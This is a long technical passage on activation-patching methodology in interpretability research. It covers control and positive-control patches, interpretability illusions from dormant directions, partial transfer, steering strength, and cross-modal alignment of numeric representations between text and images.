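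Inside one network, text and images pass through the same later layers, so such tricks are harder but still possible. A rotation fitted between conditions is a stitching matrix, and it can draw on a copy of the value that the model doesn't use in text. Even without a map, later tokens may attend to a position in image runs but not in text runs. The same safeguards apply here, which are to test patches within each condition and then to test the other direction using the same subspaces and the inverse of the same map. Fitting a new map for the other direction would let each direction use different coordinates.

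Grant always reports the accuracy of the worst direction. An average would hide a failure in one direction, which the two-way test is meant to find. For example, success rates of 0.95 and 0.11 have the same average as rates of 0.53 and 0.53. When the two conditions have different native scores, it makes more sense to apply the rule to normalised recovery than to raw accuracy. In the invented experiment, the headline figure is then 0.60, with 0.82 reported beside it. The report should also include the intervals for both directions, because the lower of two noisy estimates tends to fall below the true minimum.

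## Control patches: telling transfer of the feature from other effects

A patch can change the recipient's answer into the donor's, in both directions and with high normalised recovery, without transferring the claimed feature. This can happen because an activation contains much more than one feature, and any edit can have side effects. A control patch is an edit of the same kind that should have no effect if the claim is right, so its result shows how much of the main effect could have another cause.

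### Four controls for one patch

Suppose a researcher thinks that an attention head carries the operation a sum calls for. The recipient prompt is 8 − 2 and the donor prompt is 8 + 2. If the head's activation carries "add", patching it should make the model answer 10 instead of 6. But 10 is also the donor's own answer, so it could gain for other reasons. In this invented example, the controls are:

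| Control | What the researcher patches in | Rival explanation | Result if the head carries only the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computation, different surface form | the activation from 9 − 4 | the patch brings the donor's whole context | the answer stays 6, and the donor's answer, 5, gains nothing |
| Same answer, different computation | the activation from 5 × 2 | the patch brings the answer about to be printed | 16 gains, not 10 |
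| Recipient's own activation | the activation from 8 − 2 | the patching code has a fault | nothing changes |
| Random direction of equal size | a random vector as long as the real edit | any push of this size disturbs the run | 10 gains no more than other wrong answers |

Patching in the recipient's own activation makes an edit of length zero. It can reveal a bug, such as a patch at the wrong token, but not the disturbance that a real edit causes. The random control does that by adding

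$$h' = h_r + \lVert RR^\top(h_d-h_r)\rVert\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random vector of length one. This differs from patching along a random subspace, the baseline in normalised recovery, which usually makes a much smaller edit.

The controls have to fit the claim. If the claimed feature is the number 52, shared by text and images, then typed 60 − 8 should work as well as typed 17 + 35 as a donor, since both equal 52. But the patch might carry only the model's next word. To test for this, the control donor can be a typed prompt in which the model is about to copy "52" from an earlier sentence without calculating. A second control patches typed 17 + 35 into a picture of 91 − 39. Both equal 52, so any loss of accuracy comes from something else in the donor's activation or from the disturbance caused by patching.

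### When the control moves the answer as much as the patch

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied such controls to attention heads in three language models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from five task families: arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and times. Quirke looked for four kinds of evidence that a head carries the requested computation:

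- Necessity: setting the head's output to zero lowers the log-probability of the right answer, and does so more in one task family than in the others.
- Decodability: a simple probe can predict the task from the head's activation.
- Repair: after the head has been zeroed, putting its original activation back into the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: patching the activation into a prompt that calls for a different computation changes the answer accordingly, and by more than the controls do.

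The first three were common. Adding factual questions as a sixth family gave 18 combinations of model and family. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal clearly hurt one family most. Probes on the selected heads identified the family with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93.

Time arithmetic in Qwen looked like a good candidate for transfer. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats (a loss of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7), compared with at most 0.486 in any other family. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's tokens repaired 0.82 of the damage caused by removing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 0.06. The head therefore seemed to have its effect while the model processed the question.

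Quirke then patched this head from prompts that asked for a time some hours later into prompts that asked for a time some hours earlier. The donor's answer gained 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as probable. In the control, donor and recipient both called for subtraction, so there was no new operation to transfer, yet the donor's answer gained 1.338 nats. Other candidate answers rose too, including ones that were impossible or in the wrong format. The patch had brought over the donor's context in general, so the first gain is not evidence that it transferred addition.

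The other heads that worked at the prompt's tokens failed in different ways. One head for dates in Mistral repaired all the damage caused by removing it, but moved the donor's answer by only 0.001 nats in another prompt. A head for comparisons in Llama moved the donor's answer by 0.21 nats in the wrong direction. In Mistral's comparisons, patching five heads reduced the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first from 0.730 to 0.645. The control with the same answer but a different computation reduced it more, from 0.725 to 0.600, so the drop was not evidence that the patch had transferred the comparison.

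Repairing the output by restoring a removed head's activation doesn't imply that the activation would transfer to another prompt, because the repair puts back everything the head contributed to the original one. This may include the numbers, the format or a signal that later layers need in order to work at all, so the head can be indispensable even if it doesn't carry the operation. Likewise, if restoring an image head's activation repairs the damage from removing it, that is no evidence that the activation would mean anything in text.

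Quirke also required the patch to change the model's top answer. Patching a subspace of another Qwen head that carried information about ordering raised the donor's answer by 0.222 nats. The gain grew steadily with the strength of the edit. However, no answer changed on the prompts where the model was closest to switching, and controls with the same answer moved by similar amounts.

### Positive controls and what a failed patch means

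A failed patch could also mean that the method can't detect transfer. A positive control tests this by applying the method to a case where the researcher knows a transferable state exists.

Quirke's first positive control used a function vector, an average activation from prompts that demonstrate a task through examples. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate with the same vector was zero. The control therefore showed that the method could supply a missing instruction, but not that it could override an existing one, as the patches between addition and subtraction had to do.

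Quirke trained a small two-layer transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit, and used random edits to check for overriding. All three training runs learned the task perfectly, but only one formed a compact state that carried the operation from one prompt to another. In that run, an edit along the direction between the two operations raised the rate of donor answers from 0.04 to 0.94. The strongest random edit of equal size reached 0.33, which shows how much an edit can raise the rate without the right content. The other two runs are inconclusive because they had no such state to detect.

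Neither control matches the main experiment, which tried to override an instruction by patching attention heads in a large model. The word "before" also remains in the recipient prompt, where heads outside the patch can still use it. The operation may be spread over several heads, or lie in parts of the network that Quirke did not patch. The failures therefore do not prove that the models lack a transferable state for the operation.

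Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five families. These include every model and every family, but each family had only 25 prompts, and most of the transfer results have no confidence intervals. The gap between 1.209 and 1.338 could be noise, but the claim would still lack support because it requires the patch to clearly beat the control.

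One of Quirke's negative results has a firmer bound. In Qwen, one direction clearly separated addition from subtraction inside expressions such as $(a \pm b) \times c$, but patching it produced the donor's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. The upper limit of the 95% interval is 0.109, so a large effect is unlikely for that direction at that layer. However, one of the two edits hardly affected the output at all, so its zero is less informative.

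In a test between text and images, patches within each condition can serve as positive controls. If patching a value from text into an image input has no effect, but patching in a value from another image does, the method works on images and the text patch's failure is informative. If neither patch has an effect, the experiment can't show whether the feature is shared.

### Causal effect without a stable state

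A patch that beats its controls does not show that the two conditions represent the feature alike. Opiełka and colleagues found almost no overlap between the attention heads that drive the answer and those that group prompts by concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, the driving heads' combined outputs for the same relation, such as "opposite of", were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The outputs grouped by format rather than by relation, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format.

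Adding these outputs to another prompt shows what other information they carry. The test prompt mixed English opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". A vector from English prompts about opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts about opposites favoured the beginnings of French words instead, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from the heads that group by concept raised the probability of "sweet" for all three prompt types, by 49 points for English, 54 for French and 35 for multiple-choice.

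This could mean that the driving heads matter only within their own format. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues patched between English, French and multiple-choice prompts in all six directions. In every direction, the five heads with the largest effect included one to four of the original driving heads but none of the five heads that best grouped prompts by concept. So even when the patch crosses formats, the heads with the largest causal effect are not the ones whose state is stable across formats.

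A head can transfer across formats without a stable state if later layers can use more than one code for the same relation. The multiple-choice code may work in an open-ended prompt even though the model never produces it there. A claim that two inputs share a feature therefore needs evidence from both successful insertion of a value and subspace reuse, which works with the recipient condition's own values. The recipient prompts in this experiment also had scrambled examples, so the patch had to supply a missing relation rather than override a competing one. Supplying a missing relation is the easier of the two tasks in Quirke's positive controls.

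### Switching on a dormant route

A trained direction can pass all these controls and still work through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output always equals $x$ and comes from $h_3$. The coordinate $h_1$ is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The coordinate $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is zero for every input.

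Now patch from a donor with $x = 5$ into a recipient with $x = 1$, along the direction halfway between the disconnected and the dormant coordinate, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The activations differ by $(4,0,4)$, so

$$h' = (1,0,1) + vv^\top(4,0,4) = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1).$$

The output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as the donor's, even though $h_3$, which normally supplies the answer, is still 1. The difference in $h_1$ has pushed $h_2$ to a value it never takes in an ordinary run. Patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone doesn't change the output. A random direction of equal size is a weak control for this problem because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it will rarely combine the right two components, whereas a trained direction is optimized to combine them.

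The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model read prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and had to supply the name that occurs only once. The donor and recipient prompts differed only in the order of the first two names. They trained one direction inside the MLP of layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. The MLP is a likely place for disconnected directions because its hidden activation has 3,072 numbers and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 perpendicular hidden directions have no effect on anything later.

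Makelov and colleagues measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model on average favors neither name, and above 100% it favors the wrong one.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
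| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction had a sizeable effect, although copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect without that part. When the team replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, training still found a direction, with an even larger effect. The direction therefore depended little on anything the MLP had learned. It was enough for the layer to receive information about the order of the names and be able to write to later layers that use it.

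### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the test and the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the later conference version of the original paper. In the toy network, patching $h_3$ is clearly faithful, but its direction, $(0,0,1)$, also has a disconnected part, because a change in $h_3$ can cancel one in $h_2$. Removing this part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this new direction raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. The faithful direction therefore keeps a fifth of its effect and fails the test.

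The test does even worse on the toy network than the reply suggests. The same calculation for the illusory direction gives an output of 2.6, so that direction keeps two fifths of its effect, more than the faithful one keeps. If the remaining part is rescaled to length one, as in the original code, both directions become $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, which gives the full 5, and the test cannot be used to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to produce a larger discrepancy instead. The two directions become identical because the toy network has only one output. An MLP with 768 outputs leaves more room for a difference, but losing an effect when the disconnected part is removed does not by itself prove an illusion.

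In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. GPT-2 gets about 92% of answers right, and they see flipping only 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that four heads write the information about name order and three others use it, so a patch to one component may matter without flipping many answers. Makelov and colleagues' second experiment had much stronger effects: a learned direction could make GPT-2 XL recall another fact, such as a different city for a landmark. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so, as Wu and colleagues note, such a direction may only implement "return the donor's answer".

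However, the pattern does not depend on memorising one pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs held out from training to measure their 4,300 cases of a learned effect without a clear whole-activation effect. Most of these learned effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. In rotated coordinates, the toy network computes $x - x + x$. The direction $v$ contributes $x$, the perpendicular direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $-x$, and $h_3$ contributes $x$ again. Wu and colleagues therefore regard $v$ as another valid description of where the network holds its input. Makelov and colleagues know this reading but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of signals that cancel exactly. The choice matters less for a sharing claim because, on either reading, $v$ and the perpendicular direction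 together contribute nothing to the answer in an ordinary run. A patch along $v$ has an effect only because it leaves the perpendicular direction's contribution unchanged, so it is poor evidence for how the network normally handles either input.

### Why success in both directions is not a safeguard

The mechanism works equally well in reverse. Write $v_1$ for the disconnected direction, $v_2$ for the dormant one and $\Delta$ for the donor's activation minus the recipient's. A patch along $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ moves the dormant coordinate by

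$$\tfrac12\,v_1^\top\Delta.$$

Swapping donor and recipient reverses the sign of $\Delta$ and therefore of the push. In the toy network, patching from $x=1$ into $x=5$ gives $(5,0,5)-(2,2,0) = (3,-2,5)$, and the output is $-4+5=1$, again the donor's value. Makelov and colleagues also patched GPT-2 in both orders.

Grant's two-way test can detect a map that draws on a coordinate the first network doesn't use. It doesn't detect an illusory direction, because later layers use part of that direction and patching along it works whichever run receives the patch.

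Patching between text and images is somewhat more demanding than patching between two text prompts. The disconnected part has to vary with the number in the same way for both text and images, and the dormant part has to affect the answer in both. The second condition is likely to hold, because both inputs pass through the same later layers. Two-way success could then reflect a real similarity, since text and images would both store a copy of the number along the same direction, but the network might not use that copy for either.

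An illusory route can also work in only one patching direction. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's film review, where patching a direction learned at one word had a far larger effect than patching the whole activation, much of that effect came from increased attention from the last word to the patched word. On the half of the pairs where the edit lowered this attention, the answer moved by only 0.03 of the effect of replacing the whole input. This makes sense if the attention is already close to zero, because an edit can then raise it a lot but hardly lower it. Failure in one patching direction can therefore reveal an illusory route, but success in both does not rule one out.

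More useful controls test what the site does without a trained direction. Copying the whole activation at the same site moves the disconnected and dormant parts together, so it exposes the MLP direction in GPT-2 as misleading. This control fails in the toy network because the whole activation includes $h_3$, so copying it also gives 5. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together works there, because the output then stays at 1. More generally, if adding directions to the patch makes the effect disappear, the effect depended on leaving those directions unpatched.

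Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend repeating the patch with every later attention pattern frozen at its value in the unpatched run. In the film review, this cut the learned effect from 0.86 of the whole input's effect to 0.09. Across all the sites they measured, whole-activation patches kept 0.90 of their total effect with attention frozen, so freezing attention does not block the effects of all patches.

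Ablation along the same direction can also give a misleading result. With $x=5$, setting the coordinate along $v$ to zero turns $(5,0,5)$ into $(2.5,-2.5,5)$, and the output falls from 5 to 0 although $h_3$ has not changed.

A direction trained in the residual stream needs the whole-activation comparison as much as one trained in an MLP. Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream because everything that reaches later layers passes through it, but an illusory direction can work even in a complete bottleneck. The toy network's output depends only on $h$, and the illusory direction still works there. In the film review, the whole answer passes through the last position after the final layer, yet a direction learned there had about three times the effect of replacing the entire input. A single position in an earlier layer is not a complete bottleneck, because later layers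 can still draw on the other tokens. This applies to the last position at layer 43 of 48, where Juan and colleagues compared text with images.

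## Partial transfer: what a recovery between none and all can mean

Tests of a sharing claim often give a normalised recovery somewhere between 0 and 1. It is tempting to read a recovery of one half as "the two conditions share half of the mechanism", but the score is an average, and several quite different situations can produce it:

| Situation | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
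| Complete transfer on half the items, none on the rest | Plot the effect for each item | Two separate groups, with a rule that predicts the group of new items |
| Half a shift on every item | Plot the logit movement and vary the patch strength | Movements cluster around half, and a stronger patch completes them |
| Partly overlapping directions | Also patch the recipient condition's remaining directions | The missing effect appears |
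| The same geometry in a rotated code | Fit a rotation on training pairs | Recovery rises on held-out pairs |
| A patch that misses part of the mechanism | Patch more heads, layers or positions | The larger patch closes the gap |
| Damage from unnatural activations | Patch in an equal value and read the wrong answers | Accuracy falls although the value is the same |

More than one of these can be true at once. For example, partly overlapping directions usually cause a partial shift on every item, and its size can be calculated with simple geometry.

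### How the angle between two directions limits transfer

Suppose that in images, the donor's and recipient's activations differ only along a unit direction $v$, by a distance $\delta$, so $h_d - h_r = \delta v$. Let the margin $m$ be the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's, and suppose it depends only on the coordinate along $v$: $m(h) = g\,v^\top h + c$. Copying the donor's coordinate along $v$ into the recipient then changes the margin by $g\delta$, which is the full difference in margin between the two runs.

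A researcher who found the feature in text patches along a text direction $u$ instead, at an angle $\theta$ to $v$. Since $u^\top v = \cos\theta$,

$$h' = h_r + uu^\top(\delta v) = h_r + \delta\cos\theta\,u,$$

$$m(h') - m(h_r) = g\,\delta\cos\theta\,(v^\top u) = g\,\delta\cos^2\theta.$$

The cosine appears twice because $u$ captures only part of the difference between the inputs, and only part of the resulting edit affects the answer. At 45 degrees, the margin moves by half the full amount.

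Whether the answer flips depends on where the margin started. If the recipient's margin is $-m_0$ and the donor's is $+m_0$, the patched margin is

$$-m_0 + 2m_0\cos^2\theta = m_0\cos 2\theta,$$

which is positive only below 45 degrees. With $m_0 = 4$ and only two possible answers, the results are:

| Angle | Share of full logit movement | Patched margin | Probability of donor's answer | Answer flips? |
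|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 | yes |
| 30° | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.88 | yes |
| 44° | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.53 | yes |
| 46° | 0.48 | −0.14 | 0.47 | no |
| 60° | 0.25 | −2.00 | 0.12 | no |
| 90° | 0.00 | −4.00 | 0.02 | no |

If all items had these margins, the success rate would drop from 100% to 0% between 44 and 46 degrees, while the logits hardly changed. Real items have different margins. A recipient at −6 with a donor at +2 needs 75% of the full movement, so its answer flips only below 30 degrees. A patch that moves every item exactly halfway can flip about half of the answers because some recipients start closer to the threshold. The success rate alone does not distinguish this case from one where the feature transfers completely on half the items and not at all on the others.

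The toy case also shows how the check on remaining directions works. The direction perpendicular to $u$, in the plane of $u$ and $v$, accounts for the missing $\sin^2\theta$ of the movement, so patching along both $u$ and this perpendicular direction restores all of it. With subspaces, the researcher patches along the borrowed subspace, then adds the part of the recipient condition's own subspace that lies outside it.

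The $\cos^2\theta$ rule requires the difference between inputs and the sensitivity of the output to lie along the same direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the angle between these two directions in real models by comparing the average change in the activation with the average gradient of the output. When the directions differ, a patch along a direction between them can have more effect than copying the whole activation, so the rule fails.

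Similarity between directions can also be a poor guide to transfer in practice. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on differently worded prompts for the same task. Across 12 tasks, six models and 4,032 ordered pairs of prompt templates, the cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance in transfer than task identity did. Nadaf added the vectors at strengths chosen for best accuracy, which can compensate for a poor angle, so the result does not contradict the geometry. But it does mean that researchers cannot infer recovery from a measured angle, or the reverse.

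### Looking at individual items

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show that an intermediate overall score can include near-perfect success on some inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where each letter is a comparison between two tokens. They tested the deliberately crude claim that one site in layer 7 held the final answer. Patches there gave the predicted result about 78% of the time.

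To see where the claim held, they patched each pair of inputs in both directions and searched for a group of inputs in which patching worked both ways for at least 98% of pairs. In the group they found, "$p$ and $q$" was almost always false, so the final answer was simply $r$. This suggests that the site carries $r$ rather than the answer. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are independent coin flips, a site that carries only $r$ should score 81%, because patches succeed whenever the donor's $r$ is true and in 62.5% of the other cases. The observed 78% is close to this, so it does not mean that the site holds 78% of the answer.

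The same method found a simple boundary in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. The claim was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs supported this claim in both directions, but the successes clustered among the first three statements and the last. A rule based only on position picked out inputs on which 90% of patches worked.

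High scores within a group need the same scrutiny as the overall score. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tried to isolate Llama-3.1-8B's representation of the language spoken in a city. The overall score was 14.3%, but scores within the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities were about 98%. Donor and recipient share a language within such a group, so a patch counts as successful even if it changes nothing. Patches between languages mostly failed.

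Searching for a group after seeing the results also tends to pick out inputs that succeeded by chance. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. A researcher testing text against images could try to predict the group from the size of the answer, the operation or whether the calculation requires carrying a digit. Different groups may need different explanations, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to assign each part of the input space to the candidate causal model that fits it.

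Some items may even move in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering vectors that raised the average logit difference lowered it for 3% to 50% of samples, depending on the dataset. An average recovery of one half could combine strong transfer on most items with reversed transfer on a few. This would happen if the model encoded the feature with the opposite sign for some inputs.

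### Varying the strength of the patch

An ordinary patch replaces the recipient's coordinates completely. A graded patch multiplies the change by a strength $t$:

$$h'(t) = h_r + t\,RR^\top(h_d-h_r).$$

At $t=0$ nothing changes, and $t=1$ is the ordinary patch. In the toy case, $t = 1/\cos^2\theta$ completes the transfer, so an angle of 45 degrees requires doubling the patch. If half the items do not use the borrowed direction, a stronger patch will not increase transfer on those items.

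Doubling the patch moves the activation by the right amount along $v$, but also by $\delta\tan\theta$ at a right angle to $v$. At 45 degrees, this sideways error is as large as the intended step and may disturb other features. Success at high strength is therefore weaker evidence than success at $t=1$.

The response need not be smooth either. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve for a concept's probability in a simplified model, and the curve's position depends on the context. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moves activations from one prompt to another in 50 equal steps to look for regions where the output hardly changes. If a half-strength edit stays inside such a region, it will look like no transfer, although a slightly stronger edit may have nearly the full effect.

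For this reason, a ratio of two effects at a single steering strength can mislead. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, added the same direction to models in ordinary chat and in agent tasks, then divided the agent effect by the chat effect. Across strengths, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.84 to 10.05 in one Qwen2.5-7B experiment. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the effect looked larger in agents at some strengths and smaller at others.

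Normalised recovery is also a ratio at one strength, usually $t=1$. Plotting the effects of the borrowed and native patches over a range of strengths gives a fuller comparison, including the strength at which each reaches half of its maximum effect. Pinto's Llama curves reached half of their maximum at 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in agents, and their fitted maxima were nearly equal. The range should end before the output breaks down. In one OLMo-2-7B experiment, the measured response rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the outputs had become incoherent. Fitting a curve through both points gave a difference between agents and chat of +20.4, but the strengths at which the responses first crossed one half differed by −3.6.

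### When the patch misses part of the mechanism

A patch can also recover only part of the behaviour because the site contains only some of what the behaviour needs. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, patched activations from prompts with ten examples of a rule into prompts with one. The rule was that the third word in a triple of arbitrary words repeats the first. Gemma 2-2B got 17% of answers right with one example and 99% with ten.

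Earlier work had identified three stages of attention heads for this task. Abstraction heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, induction heads predict the role that comes next, and retrieval heads find the word that fills it. Wessel patched each stage separately and then all of them together:

| Heads patched from the ten-example prompt | Accuracy with one example |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
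| Abstraction | 19.5% |
| Induction | 70.5% |
| Induction, from a donor with entirely different words | 54.0% |
| Retrieval | 67.0% |
| All three stages | 87.5% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% |

Patching only the retrieval heads recovers 61% of the possible improvement from 16.5% to 99%, and patching all three stages recovers 86%. The extra 25 points come from a more complete patch, not from greater similarity between the two kinds of prompt. Wessel suggests that the remaining gap may come from heads that contribute equally to this rule and its alternative, because the selection method picked out only heads that distinguish the two.

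Wessel also argues that the retrieval heads cannot simply have inserted the answer, since accuracy would then have reached 99%. But a patch could insert the answer too weakly for the model to output it every time. The donor with different words is better evidence that the patch carries a rule, because that donor could not supply the right word and patching in its induction heads still raised accuracy to 54%.

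The gains from patching each stage separately add up to 107.5 percentage points, but patching all of them together gains only 71. Separate effects need not add up to the joint effect, because one component's effect can depend on the state of another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary patching includes these interactions in the effect it assigns to a single component, so the recovery from patching a component does not measure its share of the mechanism. The interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and become negligible when the network's response between the two is nearly linear.

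Normalised recovery can also hide an incomplete site. If the native and borrowed patches both succeed in 30% of cases, recovery is 1, even though both leave most answers unchanged. Researchers should report the raw native score alongside the ratio and test a larger patch to check what the site lacks.

### When the patched activation is unnatural

Patching combines parts of two natural activations, and the network may never produce that combination on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The paper also reports activations that depart from the natural ones in real models, with differences of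 means, DAS and sparse autoencoders.

A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but otherwise it can reduce transfer by disturbing the rest of the computation. The control that patches in an equal value measures this loss. If patching a typed sum into a picture with the same answer leaves only 70% of answers correct, a 50% success rate with different answers is already close to the highest rate the method allows.

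The patched model's wrong answers also help explain a partial recovery. If the model usually still gives the recipient's answer, the patch was probably too weak or missed the mechanism. If it often gives unrelated numbers, the patch may have damaged the computation, or the patched code may mean something else in the recipient condition.

Unnatural activations can also make partial transfer look better than it is. To test how well researchers can detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which successful patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they tried to identify these successes by measuring how far each patched activation was from its nearest natural neighbours. This method did worse than chance in all four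 models.

A test later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its usual range for the answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This detected hidden pathways well when they pushed individual neurons out of range, but often missed them when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on out-of-range neurons, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did in one grammatical task, for directions trained outside the subspace that normally carries the feature. A partial success that passes this test is more credible, but the test does not rule out every unnatural pathway.

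### Numbers in text and images

The arithmetic study by Juan and colleagues shows how much an alignment can change a partial result. Its four conditions were typed and pictured versions of addition and subtraction. The researchers used DAS to train a subspace for each condition. They chose 22 dimensions because it was the smallest of three tested sizes to keep at least 90% of the success of 32 dimensions in every condition.

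Within text or within images, reusing a subspace for the other operation recovered 77.3% of the native effect on average. Between text and images, reuse recovered an average of 53.2% for the same operation and about 38% for the other operation. The next step was to test whether a rotated code explained the loss. One reason to expect a rotated code is that *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found that models trained on artificial languages could develop similar geometry for two languages along different directions when the training data contained no signal linking them.

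With each fitted map tested on held-out expressions, normalised recovery for the same operation was:

| Method | Text to image, addition | Text to image, subtraction | Image to text, addition | Image to text, subtraction | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed subspace, no map | 30.3% | 53.4% | 59.9% | 69.2% | 53.2% |
| Fitted rotation | 53.1% | 81.1% | 70.4% | 82.8% | 71.8% |
| Fitted rotation and scale | 79.1% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 91.4% |
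| Any linear map | 88.9% | 99.3% | 100.1% | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| Scale alone | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Random rotation | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Random rotation and scale | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Besides lacking a rotation, the first row differs from the others in its donor and subspace. It patches along the borrowed directions with a donor from the recipient's own condition, whereas the maps write a step from the other condition into the recipient's native subspace. The random rotations show that using the native subspace is not enough by itself to change the answer correctly.

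Scaling alone could have failed even if the two subspaces were identical. DAS can describe the same subspace with many different sets of axes, so the first coordinate in text need not match the first in images. The evidence that the directions differ comes from the first row, because patching along a subspace does not depend on the choice of axes inside it. A useful extra control would project the text step directly onto the image subspace, without a fitted map.

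A fitted map might also create a correspondence that the network does not have. This risk is limited here because a rotation and scale in 22 dimensions have only 232 adjustable numbers and must line up a hundred values with 22 coordinates each. Fitting a rotation to deliberately mismatched values would test for this risk, but a random rotation does not, because it isn't fitted to the data. Juan and colleagues ran the mismatched test on the geometry of the 13 hidden directions, those with no direct effect on the next digit. For values left out of the fit, their correctly matched maps picked the right value from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% after shuffling, which is about chance.

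The maps could also be composed. Going from typed addition to pictured subtraction through an intermediate condition gave an average recovery of 79.9% over the four such pairs, against 80.7% when that relation was fitted directly. The correspondence was spread across most of the 22 directions, as 16 to 19 of them were needed to reach 95% of the full map's effect. A rotation with one scale will not always do so well. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared activations under different prompts and found that even rotations with a separate scale for each axis fitted clearly worse than general linear maps, especially in later layers.

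The fitted scales were 0.639 and 0.658 from text to images, and 1.283 and 1.271 from images to text. Multiplying each text-to-image scale by its image-to-text counterpart gives about 0.82 and 0.84, whereas an exact relation would give 1. When the rotated steps do not match perfectly, least squares shrinks the scales in both directions by the same factor. Dividing the text-to-image scale by the image-to-text scale cancels this factor and gives the squared ratio of image to text step lengths, provided both fits used the same pairs. By this calculation, steps between numbers are about 0.71 times as long in images as in text, somewhat more than the 0.65 from the text-to-image fits alone.

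### Partial patches and the next digit

In the same study, the 13 hidden directions and the 9 that affect the choice of the next digit each did little when patched alone. In tests where the possible answers differed in both digits, patching only the 9 gave the donor's complete answer in 10.4% of cases, and patching only the 13 gave it in 4.4%. Patching all 22 together gave it in 74.5%.

The failures also differed. With only the 13 directions patched, the model kept the recipient's answer in 75.9% of cases. With only the 9 patched, it kept that answer in 17.4%, and most of the other answers were numbers that matched neither input. The 9 directions set the first digit but left the second without consistent information.

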